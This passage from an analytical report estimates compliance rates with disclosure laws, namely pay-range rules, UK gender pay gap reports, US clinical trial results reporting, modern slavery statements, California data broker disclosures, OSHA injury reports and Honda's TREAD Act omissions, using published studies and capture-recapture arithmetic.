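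| Honolulu, Indeed, September 2023 to September 2024 | 51.7% | 80.5% | 60% | 54% |
| New York State, Indeed, August 2023 to September 2024 | 61% | 97.7% | 94% | 93% |

For the two Indeed rows, the last column assumes that the share would otherwise have risen by 5.6 points, as it did nationally. Four of the five estimates are close to half, although the starting shares ranged from 10% to 52%.

New York State is the exception, probably because its figure covers only one website, Indeed. In July 2023 Indeed posted a notice about the coming state law that told employers how to appeal if it had taken down their adverts. An Indeed spokesman later told a reporter that anyone posting a new New York City job through the site had to give the pay or certify that the law didn't apply. The 97.7% probably shows what happens when a website refuses incomplete adverts, rather than what employers do when left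 to themselves.

Estimating how many employers comply requires before and after figures from the same series. Hatton and colleagues put the national share of job adverts that state pay at about 15% in 2022, while Arnold and colleagues, also using Lightcast data, found 30% to 40% in the states outside Colorado in 2020 and 2021. The two teams must have selected or read the adverts differently, so combining a "before" figure from one with an "after" figure from the other could give a very misleading take-up rate.

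### What happened to the holdouts

*Do Employers Comply with Pay Transparency Requirements in Job Postings?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, estimates that about 24% of covered job adverts in Colorado, California, Washington and New York City did not comply with pay-disclosure rules in January 2025, four years after Colorado's law took effect. Together, these places account for about a fifth of American job adverts.

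It was again hard to determine how many adverts the laws covered. California and Washington exempt employers with fewer than 15 workers, New York City exempts those with fewer than four, and Colorado exempts only those with no workers in the state. The economists did not know every employer's size, so they estimated the share of adverts that would show pay if every covered employer complied. About 87% of Lightcast adverts in the four places came from firms with at least 11 employees. The economists used this figure as their estimate and attributed any shortfall to violations.

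That ceiling is right only if exempt employers never show pay, but the same post finds that firms with ten or fewer employees show it about as often as large ones. If 24% of covered adverts lack pay and exempt firms show none, 66% of all adverts show pay. If exempt firms show pay at the same rate as covered firms, that 66% is also the share of covered adverts that comply, and 34% don't.

An error in the other direction arises when job sites copy adverts from one another and lose the pay information. New York City Council's January 2025 report, *New York City Strives for Pay Equity*, found a salary range in 89% of about 49,000 adverts on Indeed and 56% of about 16,500 on Google for Jobs in late 2023. Of the 374 adverts on Indeed for the city's public hospital system, 300 omitted pay, but the originals that Council staff checked on the hospitals' own website included it. Estimates of noncompliance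 from copied adverts are therefore likely to be too high, but nobody has measured by how much.

The share of job adverts that list pay has kept rising. On Indeed, Colorado's share rose from 81% in August 2023 (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2023) to 88% in September 2024, and Washington's from 75% to 90%. The District of Columbia, whose law had applied only since June 2024, was at 66.5%. The best figures for 2026 are totals for groups of states from Aspen Tech Labs, which sells data on job adverts. Nattar (2026) reports in *Q2 2026 U.S. Job Market Pulse* that 81.2% of adverts in states with pay laws listed a salary in June 2026, up from 74.2% a year earlier. In states without such laws, the share rose from 38.3% to 42.7%.

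If the states with laws would otherwise have looked like the states without them, these figures imply a take-up rate of 67% (38.5 points out of 57.3). That is probably too high, because employers in the states that passed laws already tended to be more open. Part of the recent rise also comes from states that have only just joined the group. Nattar (2026), an earlier post in *Salary Transparency in Hiring*, reports one-year increases of 28.1 points in Massachusetts and 27.7 points in New Jersey, where requirements took effect in 2025. It also reports that the national share fell from 55.3% in January 2026 to 54.2% in March.

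Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found a similar jump in Ontario, Canada, where the share of job adverts that stated pay rose by roughly 30 percentage points in the year to June 2026, after the province began to require it. The same legislation led more employers to mention AI in their adverts, often in the sectors where pay disclosure grew most.

### Do large firms comply more?

In a draft paper, Feng found that employers with more job adverts were more likely to show pay after Colorado's law took effect, but not before. Feng suggests this is because applicants are more likely to come across and report a large employer's violations. By the New York Fed's count, however, firms in the three largest size classes show pay no more often than firms with ten or fewer employees.

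Much of this disagreement comes from comparing levels with changes. The New York Fed's economists found that the largest firms were the least likely to show pay before the laws. If those firms ended level with the smallest, they changed the most. To use invented figures, if large firms went from 20% to 65% and small ones from 40% to 65%, their shares would now be equal, but the take-up rate would be 56% for the large firms and 42% for the small. Arnold and colleagues found the same pattern in Colorado, where the law had a stronger effect on large firms because many small ones already showed pay in every advert.

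The rest of the difference may come from measurement. Feng and Arnold and colleagues measure an employer's size by its number of job adverts, while the New York Fed uses its number of employees, so a restaurant chain with high turnover could be large on the first measure and medium-sized on the second. Feng's data also cover only adverts on company websites in one state, up to 2022. The evidence supports the claim that large employers respond more to a new law, but not that they end up complying fully. In California and Washington they only match firms that mostly have no duty to comply, which reflects badly on them.

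Large employers also tend to comply in part. In Colorado in 2021, more than 80% of firms with over 100 adverts showed pay in some adverts but not others, compared with just over 30% of firms with 10 to 100 adverts. The compliance rate among employers therefore depends heavily on whether a company that shows pay in 60% of its adverts counts as compliant.

Employers were least likely to state pay for the best-paid work. In 2021 about 65% of adverts in the lowest-paid tenth of occupations showed pay, against less than 50% in the highest-paid tenth. Arnold and colleagues take this as evidence that employers want to be able to bargain over high salaries. In the first section's inequality, H is the harm from what a disclosure reveals, and it is higher for a lawyer's salary than for a cleaner's. The law and the fine were the same for both, so the difference in H is the more likely cause of the gap.

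For many ordinary jobs H may even be negative, because showing pay attracts applicants. In a January 2026 survey by Patriot Software that Nattar cites, 44% of recent job applicants said they were unlikely to apply for a job without a pay range. Patriot sells payroll software, and survey answers are a poor guide to behavior, but it is plausible that showing pay attracts applicants.

### Responses short of refusal

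Hogan and colleagues report that when New York's laws took effect, some companies posted very wide pay ranges, such as $50,000 to $180,000 or $140,000 to $450,000. These adverts count as publishing a range, but they tell applicants very little, and regulators could treat them as violations. Colorado's labor department has warned employers not to post one broad range for both janitors and accountants unless they really expect to pay either of them any amount within it.

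Very wide pay ranges were rare, though they made the news. The New York City Council found that the top of the range was less than double the bottom in 97% of the adverts that gave one. Many of the widest ranges were for sales jobs that pay commission, where a wide range may be honest. In Colorado, Feng found that the share of ranges with a top more than 1.5 times the bottom rose by about five percentage points, while Arnold and colleagues found no widening. HR Reporter's *How many Canadian job ads include salary info for HR jobs?* (2026) describes an Indeed analysis of Ontario in which the typical spread grew from 16% to 18%. Employers who had been reluctant to state pay before the law were somewhat less precise when they did. On this evidence, a forecaster should expect a disclosure law to produce a little vagueness from employers who had been reluctant to disclose, but not much outright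 evasion.

Soon after Colorado's law took effect, some companies tried to avoid it by advertising remote jobs that people in Colorado could not apply for. The labor department replied that an employer with even one worker in Colorado must state the pay for remote jobs, whether or not the advert excludes Coloradans. After that, the tactic worked only for companies with no staff in the state. It was also easy to spot, because the exclusion was in the advert. Arnold and colleagues found no fall in the number of Colorado adverts, so the tactic can't have been common.

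Colorado usually sends a letter asking the employer to fix the advert before it considers a fine, and most employers do fix it, according to Feng. New York City's cure period gives first-time violators the same chance. The prompt corrections in Colorado suggest that many of those caught hadn't known about the law or hadn't given it much thought. The New York Fed's economists could not tell from their data whether employers were unaware of the law or were deliberately withholding pay information. The difference matters for a forecast because a letter corrects ignorance but may do little about deliberate withholding.

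### Complaints, investigations and fines

By October 2024, nearly four years after its pay-transparency law took effect, Colorado had received 1,747 complaints and collected $238,000 in fines, according to a source that Arnold and colleagues cite. The law allows fines of $500 to $10,000 per advert, so the total would cover at most 476 fines, or about one for every four complaints. The state nevertheless estimated that compliance had passed 80% by late 2023.

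New York City's record is thinner. The city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the salary law, brought its first public case in October 2023, 11 months after the law took effect. The City Council's report counts more than 50 cases by January 2025. The commission had published 32 of them, 28 against employers, including Tesla and Bank of New York Mellon, and four against job sites. The commission had closed 27 without announcing their outcomes, so other employers could not learn whether anyone had paid a fine.

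The commission looked for violations, unlike the city agency in charge of hiring software. It ran 190 tests of job adverts in the year to June 2023 and 295 in the following year, and it brought most of its cases itself. People who noticed a missing pay range usually just left a tip. But the commission's legal staff shrank from 29 in 2019 to 13 in 2023.

The Council's list of cases allows a rough estimate of the chance of detection. Its 28 employers had 94 adverts without pay in total. In October and November 2023 alone, employers posted about 100,600 adverts for jobs in the city. If 11% lacked a pay range, as on Indeed, that is about 11,000 adverts. Even if half of those had lost their range in copying, the 94 would be under 2% of the rest, and the inspections that found them covered a different and longer period. Most employers complied even though the low chance of detection and the cure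 period made the expected penalty practically nothing for an employer with a clean record.

The four cases against job sites may have had more effect than the other 28, because each site controls far more adverts than any employer does. One was a complaint against Indeed, which had more than 58,000 New York City adverts. The commission withdrew it in February 2024, after Indeed explained its policy on salary information. That policy already existed in some form, so the complaint can't have been the only reason for it.

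Some states let job applicants sue. Washington has done so since 2023, and its share of Indeed postings that disclosed pay in September 2024 was only two points above that of Colorado, where the state enforces the law. Two states are too few to show whether letting applicants sue raises compliance, and the figures don't account for Washington's exemption for small employers. Virginia will provide another case to compare. Its law, in force since 1 July 2026, covers employers of any size and lets individuals sue, according to Cooley's *Show Me the Money (or the Wage Range)* (2026).

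### Britain's gender pay gap reports

British employers with at least 250 employees have had to publish the gap between men's and women's pay since April 2017, as Arnold and colleagues mention in an earlier version of their paper. Each employer files the same few figures once a year, by a fixed date, on one government website that anyone can search. The regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, can compare the filings with its own list of large employers and write to those that are missing. It has no similar list of job adverts to check for missing salaries, because adverts appear and vanish every day.

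About 10,000 employers, or 87% of those the commission had identified as covered, filed by the first deadline in April 2018. The commission pursued the roughly 1,500 that had not, and by August it announced that every employer it had identified had filed. That count excludes any large employer missing from its list. The commission did this with weak powers, since the regulations contain no automatic fine and it would have had to investigate and go to court to obtain one.

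In March 2020, days before the deadline, the authorities suspended enforcement because of the pandemic. Thousands of employers that had filed the year before did not file, although the website and form had not changed. Filings returned to more than 10,000 for the following year, when enforcement resumed. This pattern suggests that enforcement increased compliance, but employers were also struggling with closures and furloughs in spring 2020, so the suspension can't explain the whole drop.

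Some employers probably filed inaccurate figures. In December 2017 the *Financial Times* analyzed the early filings and found statistically improbable figures from about one employer in 20. Some had reported identical mean and median pay gaps, for example, which is very unlikely in a real workforce. This kind of check misses wrong figures that look plausible, so the error rate in those filings was probably higher than 5 percent.

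### The EU directive

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive includes both duties, disclosing pay ranges to applicants and reporting gender pay gaps. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to put it into national law, and private employers generally have no obligations under it until their own country has done so. Poland brought in its rules for job applicants early, in December 2025. The Dutch government announced months before the deadline that it would miss it and was aiming for January 2027. A forecast about employers in a particular country therefore has to start with whether its government has put the directive into law.

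European job adverts will be a worse guide to compliance than American ones. The EU directive lets an employer give applicants the pay range privately before the interview instead of printing it in the advert, so an advert without pay may be legal. The gender pay gap reports should be easier to count. Employers with at least 150 workers must file their first by 7 June 2027.

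## Laws that require published filings: clinical trials, supply chains and data brokers

Compliance with most disclosure laws is harder to measure than compliance with Britain's pay-gap reporting law. Sponsors of American clinical trials file on a single registry, but the public can't see exactly which trials the law covers. Companies covered by British and Californian supply-chain laws post statements on their own websites. California's data brokers also post their disclosures on their own websites, but the state publishes a list of the brokers.

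### Clinical trials

A drug company or university that tests a treatment and gets a disappointing result may have little reason to publish it, so doctors mostly see the successes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 was meant to fix this. It covers most trials of FDA-regulated drugs, vaccines and devices, except the earliest ones. The sponsor, the organization legally responsible for the trial, must post the results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last patient's final check for the main outcome. The government took until 2016 to issue a regulation specifying which trials the law covers, and the first results under that regulation were due in January 2018. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each missing result.

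DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) provide the best measurement, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. They downloaded the whole registry in September 2019, when it held 316,342 trials. They removed trials that the law didn't cover, trials whose results were not yet due, and 666 with official permission to delay, which left 4,209. Sponsors had posted results for 2,686 of these (63.8%), but only 1,722 (40.9%) on time. The published level requires disclosure on time, so only the 40.9% meets it.

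The researchers left out trials whose registry entries were unclear about whether results were due. Sponsors with sloppy entries are probably also worse at posting results, so the true rates may be a little lower. The researchers did not check the quality of the posted results. Earlier research they cite found registry results generally good and in many ways more complete than journal articles, probably because sponsors fill in a standard form that registry staff then check.

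Company sponsors did better than universities and hospitals. After adjusting for features such as the size of the sponsor and the type of trial, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of posting results on time were 3.08 times as high. If 28% of non-industry trials were on time, for example, that would correspond to about 55% of comparable company trials. The gap was smaller for posting results at all, with an odds ratio of 1.62.

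Experience mattered more than the type of sponsor. The odds of ever posting results were 17 times as high for the quarter of sponsors with the most registered trials as for the quarter with the fewest. If the smallest sponsors posted 30% of their results, the largest would post 88%. The likely reason is the cost of preparing the disclosure (C), which is low for an organization whose staff post results every month and high for a hospital doctor doing it for the first time.

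Once a trial was overdue, a company's results were more likely than a university's to stay missing. H, the harm from what a disclosure reveals, may also explain this difference. Universities may mostly be late because of overwork, while companies with overdue results may more often have decided to hold them back. The data don't cover motives, but the campaign group TranspariMED also thinks that deliberate concealment is less of a problem in universities, where researchers have little career incentive to write up a failed trial (*FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, 2026).

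Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4% on time, or about 61 of only 194 trials due.

DeVito and colleagues attribute the poor compliance to a lack of enforcement. They found no public record of the FDA enforcing the regulation, although they estimate it could have collected more than $4 billion in fines. Their explanation is plausible, but no group of sponsors faced fines, so there was no basis for comparison. By 2026 the FDA still had not fined anyone. Its toughest step was a formal notice, like those it sent to two drug companies in October (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*).

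### The newest trial figures

The same Oxford group runs a website that tracks every trial it believes is due to report results. According to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, the registry's managers know which trials the law covers but don't publish this, so the tracker infers it from other data. In February 2024 the tracker showed results for 16,135 of 20,855 covered trials, or 77.4%, as reported by the drug-safety newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills.

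The rise from 63.8% in 2019 looks like progress, because sponsors posted results for 72% to 81% of the trials that fell due since then. Between the two counts, 16,646 more trials fell due and sponsors posted 13,449 more sets of results. The share is 81% if sponsors had still posted none of the results missing in 2019, and 72% if they had posted all of them.

But the later count also gave sponsors more time. By February 2024 some results had been due for six years, compared with at most 20 months in September 2019. Late posting is common. By September 2019, sponsors had posted results for 964 of the 2,487 trials that had missed the deadline. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, a study of trials for an aggressive brain cancer, cites earlier work showing that many trials report their results late or never. The increase since 2019 may therefore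 come from late results accumulating, with no change in how many sponsors meet the deadline.

In 2026, an internal FDA analysis found no results for 29.6% of the trials "highly likely" to be covered, while TranspariMED put the tracker's figure at 21.5%. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the FDA did not disclose which years it examined or how many of the trials tested drugs rather than devices.

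Judging by its own numbers, the FDA seems to have examined a smaller set of trials. It sent reminders about slightly more than 3,000 trials. If those were all the trials with missing results, the full set was about 10,000 (3,000 divided by 0.296), roughly half the number on the tracker two years earlier. A set limited to recent trials would have a higher share of missing results, because fewer sponsors would have had time to post late. But the FDA may have written to only some of the sponsors with missing results.

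According to the 2026 figures, between 70% and 79% of trials have results, counting late ones. These figures don't include a new on-time rate, so the 2019 figure of 40.9% is still the best available. A forecast of whether a document will appear by its deadline should start from 41%, and a forecast of whether it will ever appear should start from 70% to 79%.

These averages hide large differences between fields. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2024) covers one class of diabetes drugs, developed mostly by large companies. Sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials that the law covered, or 89%. They had also posted 177 of the 687 completed trials that it didn't cover, or 26%. If the covered trials would otherwise have behaved like the rest, the take-up rate was 85%:

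(89 − 26) / (100 − 26) = 63 / 74 = 85%

That assumption favors the law. The covered trials have ties to the United States and probably come more often from companies seeking approval there. Those companies had other reasons to be orderly.

European sponsors have a similar record. An earlier study by the Oxford group found that sponsors had met EU reporting rules for 49.5% of trials. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a newer academic study, which found that half of all European medicine trials violated the EU's latest transparency law. Bruckner founded TranspariMED, which campaigns for stricter enforcement.

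### Supply-chain statements

Section 54 of Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 applies to companies that do business in the UK and have a turnover of at least £36 million. Each year they must publish a statement of the steps they have taken to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. The board must approve it, a director must sign it, and the company must link to it from a prominent place on its homepage. The act suggests six topics, including the company's policies, its checks on suppliers and its staff training, but doesn't require any of them. A company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps.

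The Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act, which three British parliamentarians carried out for the government, estimated in 2019 that about 40% of covered companies were not complying at all, which implies that about 60% published something. The estimate is rough because the government has no list of covered companies. In 2018 the Home Office wrote to 17,000 businesses about the duty to publish a statement, while campaigners had put the number covered at around 10,000. If 6,000 companies had published statements, the compliance rate would have been 60% on the campaigners' figure and 35% on the Home Office's. The act also sets no deadline within the year, so it is hard to tell when a statement is late.

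Completeness was much lower. In 2016 two campaigning organizations, the CORE Coalition and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, analyzed about 75 of the first statements. Fewer than a third had both a director's signature and a link on the homepage, and about one in eight also covered all six suggested topics. The law was still new to companies, so later statements may be better.

If a company publishes nothing, the government's only remedy is to ask a court to order it to publish. By late 2024, when a House of Lords committee reviewed the act, the government had never done so. If it won such a case, the company would only have to publish what it should have published already and pay some legal costs. In the inequality from the first section, F is therefore close to zero even if detection is certain, much as it would be under a law whose cure period never ended. That leaves R, the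 reputational loss, which is probably small for a company that sells industrial parts to other businesses and has no well-known brand.

California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act, in force since 2012, has almost the same design. It covers retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have worldwide receipts above $100 million. They must disclose on their websites "to what extent, if any" they do five things, such as auditing suppliers and training staff. A company that does none of them can comply by saying so. The attorney general can seek a court order but not a fine. The state's tax authority sends the attorney general a list of covered companies every year, but the state publishes neither the list nor a compliance rate.

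In a *Journal of Business Ethics* paper, Birkey, Guidry, Islam and Patten studied 105 retailers subject to the California act. Most had published a disclosure, but the researchers judged the content more symbolic than substantive. They also found that the retailers' share prices fell when the act passed, so investors expected it to cost these companies something. Large retailers are among the most visible companies the act covers, so the disclosure rate could be much lower among manufacturers with no public profile.

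Under both laws, many companies publish even though there is no penalty for not publishing, because their lawyers, customers or investors expect it. But a statement with little information is easy to write, safe and usually legal, so a company under mild pressure has good reason to publish one.

### Data brokers

A data broker buys and sells information about people who are not its customers. California requires brokers to register with the state and pay a fee every year. Since the Delete Act of 2023, they must also post, by 1 July, how many privacy requests they received in the previous calendar year. The law lists five kinds of request: to delete data, stop selling it, limit the use of sensitive data, disclose what the broker collects, and disclose what it sells. Brokers must also report how many requests they granted and refused and how long they took to respond.

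For *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026), Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, read and saved the privacy policies of all 522 brokers in the 2025 registry, once in June 2025 and again 45 days after the July deadline. After the deadline, 45% of the brokers had posted no figures, and only 9.2% met every transparency requirement. Compliance rose by a statistically significant amount after the deadline, but at most 53% of policies reported figures for any one kind of request. A few brokers may have posted figures later, although they had known about the duty well in advance.

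The paper's introduction describes the 9.2% as the share of brokers that reported six items, while its methods section counts five, and neither fits the paper's other figures. It found that 284 brokers (54.4%) posted at least one count, and the shares that posted each count were 53%, 53%, 52%, 36% and 36%. Subtracting each share from 54.4% gives the share that posted something but left out that count, and these five gaps add up to about 42 points. Even if no broker left out more than one count, at least 12% must have posted all five. Rounding could lower this to just under 10%, but not to 9.2%. The researchers may have applied a stricter test that included response times, or there may be an error. It is safest to read the 9.2% as the share of brokers that met every requirement, and to put the share that posted all five counts between about 10% and 36%.

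Accuracy was poor as well. For 44% of brokers, the year of the figures was wrong or impossible to verify, and for 7% the granted and refused requests did not add up to the total. Brokers also have to give the same figures to the state when they register the following year. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared the 2026 registry with what the brokers had posted, and only 27 of the 457 brokers they could match had identical figures. For 43.5%, the registry held a figure that the researchers had not found on the broker's website. Some of these may be empty fields recorded as zeros, as the state agency had done in the previous year's registry. The rest would be brokers that gave the agency their numbers but did not post them.

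The penalties also differ, with brokers owing $200 a day for failing to register but nothing for failing to post their figures. Almost half of the 522 registered brokers in the study failed to post their figures. The study can't show that the $200 penalty caused the difference in compliance, because it left out brokers that had not registered.

### How the researchers tested the request process

The researchers also tested whether people could make the requests that brokers were supposed to count. They drew 50 brokers at random from the 238 that had posted nothing, then sorted the other 284 into four equal groups by number of requests and drew 50 from each. They weighted the results because each broker that had posted nothing represented about five registered brokers, and each of the others about 1.4. For each of the 250 brokers, they went through the request pages and recorded features that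 broke the law or made a request harder.

In a test of data brokers' request pages, 43% of brokers offered no way to exercise all the rights in the law, and 37% demanded proof of identity where the law forbids it. At least one feature slowed people down on 64% of the sites. One broker made users solve eight puzzles in a row to prove they were human. The test doesn't show whether brokers deleted the data of people who completed a request.

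These obstacles affect what the published numbers mean. Among the half of sampled brokers that reported fewer requests, 55% did not let people make every kind of request, compared with 18% in the other half. A broker whose form barely works can receive almost no requests, and its filing could be complete and accurate but still mislead readers about how many people wanted their data removed.

### Brokers that never register

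The 522 brokers are only those that registered. An earlier comparison of four state registries, which Gueorguieva and colleagues cite, found hundreds of brokers registered in one state but not in others. Some may have had a lawful reason, such as holding no data on that state's residents. Nobody knows how many brokers should have registered in California and didn't. If the number were 300, an invented figure, and none of them posted figures, the share that posted anything would fall from 54% to 35%, and the share that met every requirement from 9% to 6%.

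The registry also counts some companies several times. The credit bureau TransUnion and its affiliates have seven entries, and another company appears four times under different trade names. One head office's decision can therefore count seven times, so the 522 entries represent fewer than 522 independent decisions. Being a subsidiary of a larger company was the only characteristic that predicted whether a broker posted anything. That result was barely statistically significant, and the researchers had tested several characteristics. Brokers that posted figures also had more staff and income on average, but those differences could be due to chance.

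### Comparing the laws

The table adds the British pay-gap reports, American salary ranges and New York City's hiring audits from the earlier sections.

| Law | Published | Complete | Penalty for silence | List of covered organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clinical trial results | 40.9% of trials on time, 63.8% at all (2019); 70% to 79% at all (2026) | Not measured | Over $10,000 a day per trial; no fine so far | No; the tracker infers which trials are covered |
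| UK Modern Slavery Act | About 60% of companies (2019 estimate) | Under a third of early statements met the formal requirements | Court order to publish; never used by late 2024 | No |
| California supply-chain act | Most of 105 retailers; no overall rate | Not measured | Court order to publish | Yes, but not public |
| California data brokers | 54% of registered brokers posted something (2025) | 9% | None; $200 a day for not registering | Yes, public, but only brokers that registered |
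| British gender pay gap reports | 87% of identified employers by the first deadline, all within months (2018) | Not measured | No automatic fine | Yes, the regulator's own |
| Salary ranges in job adverts, three US states and New York City | About 76% of covered adverts (2025) | Not measured | Fines, often after a chance to correct | No |
| New York City hiring audits | Between 4.6% and 100% of covered employers (2023) | At most 14% of audits | $500 to $1,500 a day | No |

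Wherever researchers measured completeness, the rate was far below the publication rate, and no more than a third of filings under any law were complete. The laws with standard forms, for trial results and pay gaps, might do better, but nobody has measured the completeness of their filings in a comparable way.

The size of the penalty in the statute predicts very little about compliance. A sponsor that fails to report one clinical trial's results for a year could owe more than $4 million, but most sponsors miss the deadline. British employers faced no automatic fine for filing their pay-gap figures late, and 87% filed on time. A list of covered organizations seems to help only if someone uses it to follow up on missing filings. California has a public list of data brokers but does not fine them for a missing figure, and almost half posted nothing. The British pay-gap regulator used its list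 to write to employers that had not filed.

The two British laws are the closest comparison. Both began in the second half of the 2010s, cover many of the same large companies and have no automatic fine. Every employer on the regulator's list had filed a pay-gap report within months, while about 40% of companies were still ignoring the slavery law after four years. The regulator's letters could explain the difference, but so could the ease of pay-gap reporting. A company can calculate its pay gap from its own payroll, whereas tracing slavery through layers of foreign suppliers is hard.

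Seven laws are too few to tell so many explanations apart, especially when the rates measure different things in different years. The laws also aren't a random sample, because researchers and campaigners tend to measure compliance where they suspect companies are ignoring the law. They rarely study a duty that nearly everyone obeys, such as printing ingredients on food packets. These rates may therefore be lower than those for disclosure laws in general.

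## Laws that require firms to report their own accidents

A firm that reports no accidents may have had none or may have hidden them, so researchers can't count missing accident reports the way they counted missing trial results. Counts of the reports that do arrive can also mislead, because the firm that reports most diligently may look like the most dangerous in its industry. Researchers get around this problem by using records of the same accidents kept by others, such as hospitals or insurers.

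### Estimating the accidents nobody reported

Suppose employers report 200 injuries to a regulator, hospitals report 150 to a health department, and 100 injuries appear on both lists. The lists together contain 250 different injuries. To estimate how many are on neither, treat the hospital list as a sample. Employers reported 100 of the 150 injuries that hospitals knew about, or two thirds. If they did equally well with the injuries that hospitals missed, their 200 reports are two thirds of the total:

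total ≈ (list A × list B) / overlap = (200 × 150) / 100 = 300

About 50 injuries are therefore on neither list, and the employers' compliance rate is 67%.

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an injury's chance of being on the other. This is often false, because some injuries are easier to notice than others. Hospitals and employers are both unlikely to miss an amputation, but both may miss a strained back. The lists then overlap more than independent lists would, so the formula underestimates the total number of injuries and overestimates the compliance rate.

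The error can be large. If 100 injuries are severe and 300 are minor, and each list catches 90% of the severe ones and 20% of the minor ones, then each list contains 150 injuries and 93 appear on both. The formula gives a total of 242 injuries and a compliance rate of 62%, but the true total is 400 and the true rate is 37.5%.

The estimate can also be too high. If an employer sends injured workers to its own clinic and reports their injuries from there, hospitals never see those cases. Poor matching also raises the estimate, since a misspelled name can make one injury look like two. If the researchers in the first example had missed 10 of the 100 matches, they would have estimated 333 injuries instead of 300.

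Researchers can reduce the bias by adjusting for characteristics that affect an injury's chance of appearing on each list. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* matched 70,063 injuries in a national register with 44,075 in an insurer's records and found 31,189 in both. The plain formula puts about 16,100 injuries on neither list, but the study's estimate, adjusted for sex, age and country of birth, was 13,522. The study also found that 22.6% of injuries to workers in insecure jobs went unreported, compared with 15% for those in standard jobs.

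Norwegian researchers tested the method on workplace deaths. Their estimates from two registers agreed with the number of deaths they found in four, according to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*. This is encouraging, but deaths are much harder to hide than injuries, and the test required only that the confidence intervals overlap.

### Workplace injuries

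American employers must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) about a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours of finding out. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* used hospitals' reports to a separate injury-tracking system to check how many admissions Michigan employers reported from 2016 to 2018.

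Employers reported 1,260 workers and hospitals reported 2,238, with 611 on both lists. Employers reported 44% of the 2,887 workers on at least one list. The yearly share reported by employers rose from 42.0% to 45.0%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

That 44% is an upper bound because the denominator omits workers whom neither side reported. The two-list formula gives about 4,600 workers in total and a compliance rate of 27%. All of these injuries required hospitalization, which should reduce but not eliminate the bias from mixing severe and minor cases. A forecaster could reasonably use a range of 27% to 44%.

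Employers also sent in 257 reports that the researchers excluded, about one in six of the total. Some were for heart attacks, and others were for emergency visits without an overnight stay. Employers that report incidents they don't have to report have probably misunderstood the rule, so confusion likely explains some of the missing reports too.

Less serious injuries give a somewhat higher rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers every year, and they answer from their own injury logs. *Analyzing Workers’ Compensation Claims and Payments* cites a study that matched this survey with workers' compensation claims in six states. The survey missed almost 340,000 injuries that cost working time, the compensation system missed over 180,000, and about 69,000 were in neither. If the lists were independent, the same logic works on the misses:

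total ≈ (340,000 × 180,000) / 69,000 ≈ 890,000

The employers' survey would then have captured about 62%. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occupational Health* cites an estimate that the compensation records were also incomplete, capturing about 75% of such injuries in California in 2007 and 2008.

Some of the missing cases never reached the employer. *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a review of earlier research, notes that all injury statistics depend on workers reporting their injuries, and that many have trouble doing so even though the law bans retaliation. Employers can't report injuries they don't hear about, so an employer that frightens its staff into silence ends up with a clean record.

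OSHA also requires many workplaces to submit an electronic summary of their injuries each year. This duty has a fixed date, so it resembles the filings in the previous section. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used census data to estimate how many workplaces the rule covered. Employers filed 2016 summaries for 35% of these workplaces, rising to 42% for 2017 and 46% for 2018 (212,000 of 459,000). The rate rose as employers got used to the rule, but most covered workplaces still did not file for 2018.

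Few employers that failed to file injury reports with OSHA ran much risk of a fine. In 2019, OSHA identified nearly 220,000 employers that might not have filed, but it mailed reminders to only about 27,000, according to an article reproduced in the House Committee on Education and Labor's *Watchdog Finds OSHA Injury Reporting Woes, Limited Enforcement*. It had no budget to contact the rest or to find out whether the reminders had worked. It issued 95 citations that year, about one for every 2,300 suspected violators. Even if each citation had carried the maximum fine of about $13,000, the expected penalty would have been roughly $6 per suspected violator.

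OSHA has since tripled the number of postcards it sends and set up a national program to find employers that don't file. Citations rose to 369 in 2022. GAO reports that more workplaces now file but gives no new compliance rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Vehicle defects

The TREAD Act, which Congress passed in 2000 after a series of fatal tire failures, requires carmakers to send quarterly "early warning" reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The reports cover claims of death and injury. They also include counts of property damage claims, consumer complaints and warranty claims, so that the agency can spot a defect before it kills many people.

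Honda left 1,729 death and injury claims out of its reports between 2003 and 2014. It reported 1,114, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*, so its compliance rate over those 11 years was 39%. That rate covers only the claims Honda had on file and excludes people who were hurt but never made a claim.

Honda blamed its failure to report death and injury claims on errors in data entry and computer coding, and on an overly narrow reading of what counted as written notice of a claim. It had also left out some warranty claims, including those it had paid as goodwill. Under a settlement with NHTSA, Honda admitted that it had broken the law and paid $70 million in January 2015. Even if the whole penalty had been for the death and injury claims, it would have been about $40,000 per claim.

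Honda's omissions lasted 11 years, even though it was a large company with lawyers, a known duty to report, and a regulator that received its reports every quarter. Honda had known about the omissions since 2011. The radio station WVPE reported that the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, was among the first to raise the matter publicly, in an open letter to NHTSA in October 2014. The settlement came three months later.

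In 2014 the agency issued more than $126 million in civil penalties, which was more than it had collected in its previous 43 years, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. A carmaker deciding in 2005 how carefully to count its claims therefore had little reason to expect a fine of any size.

### Automated driving

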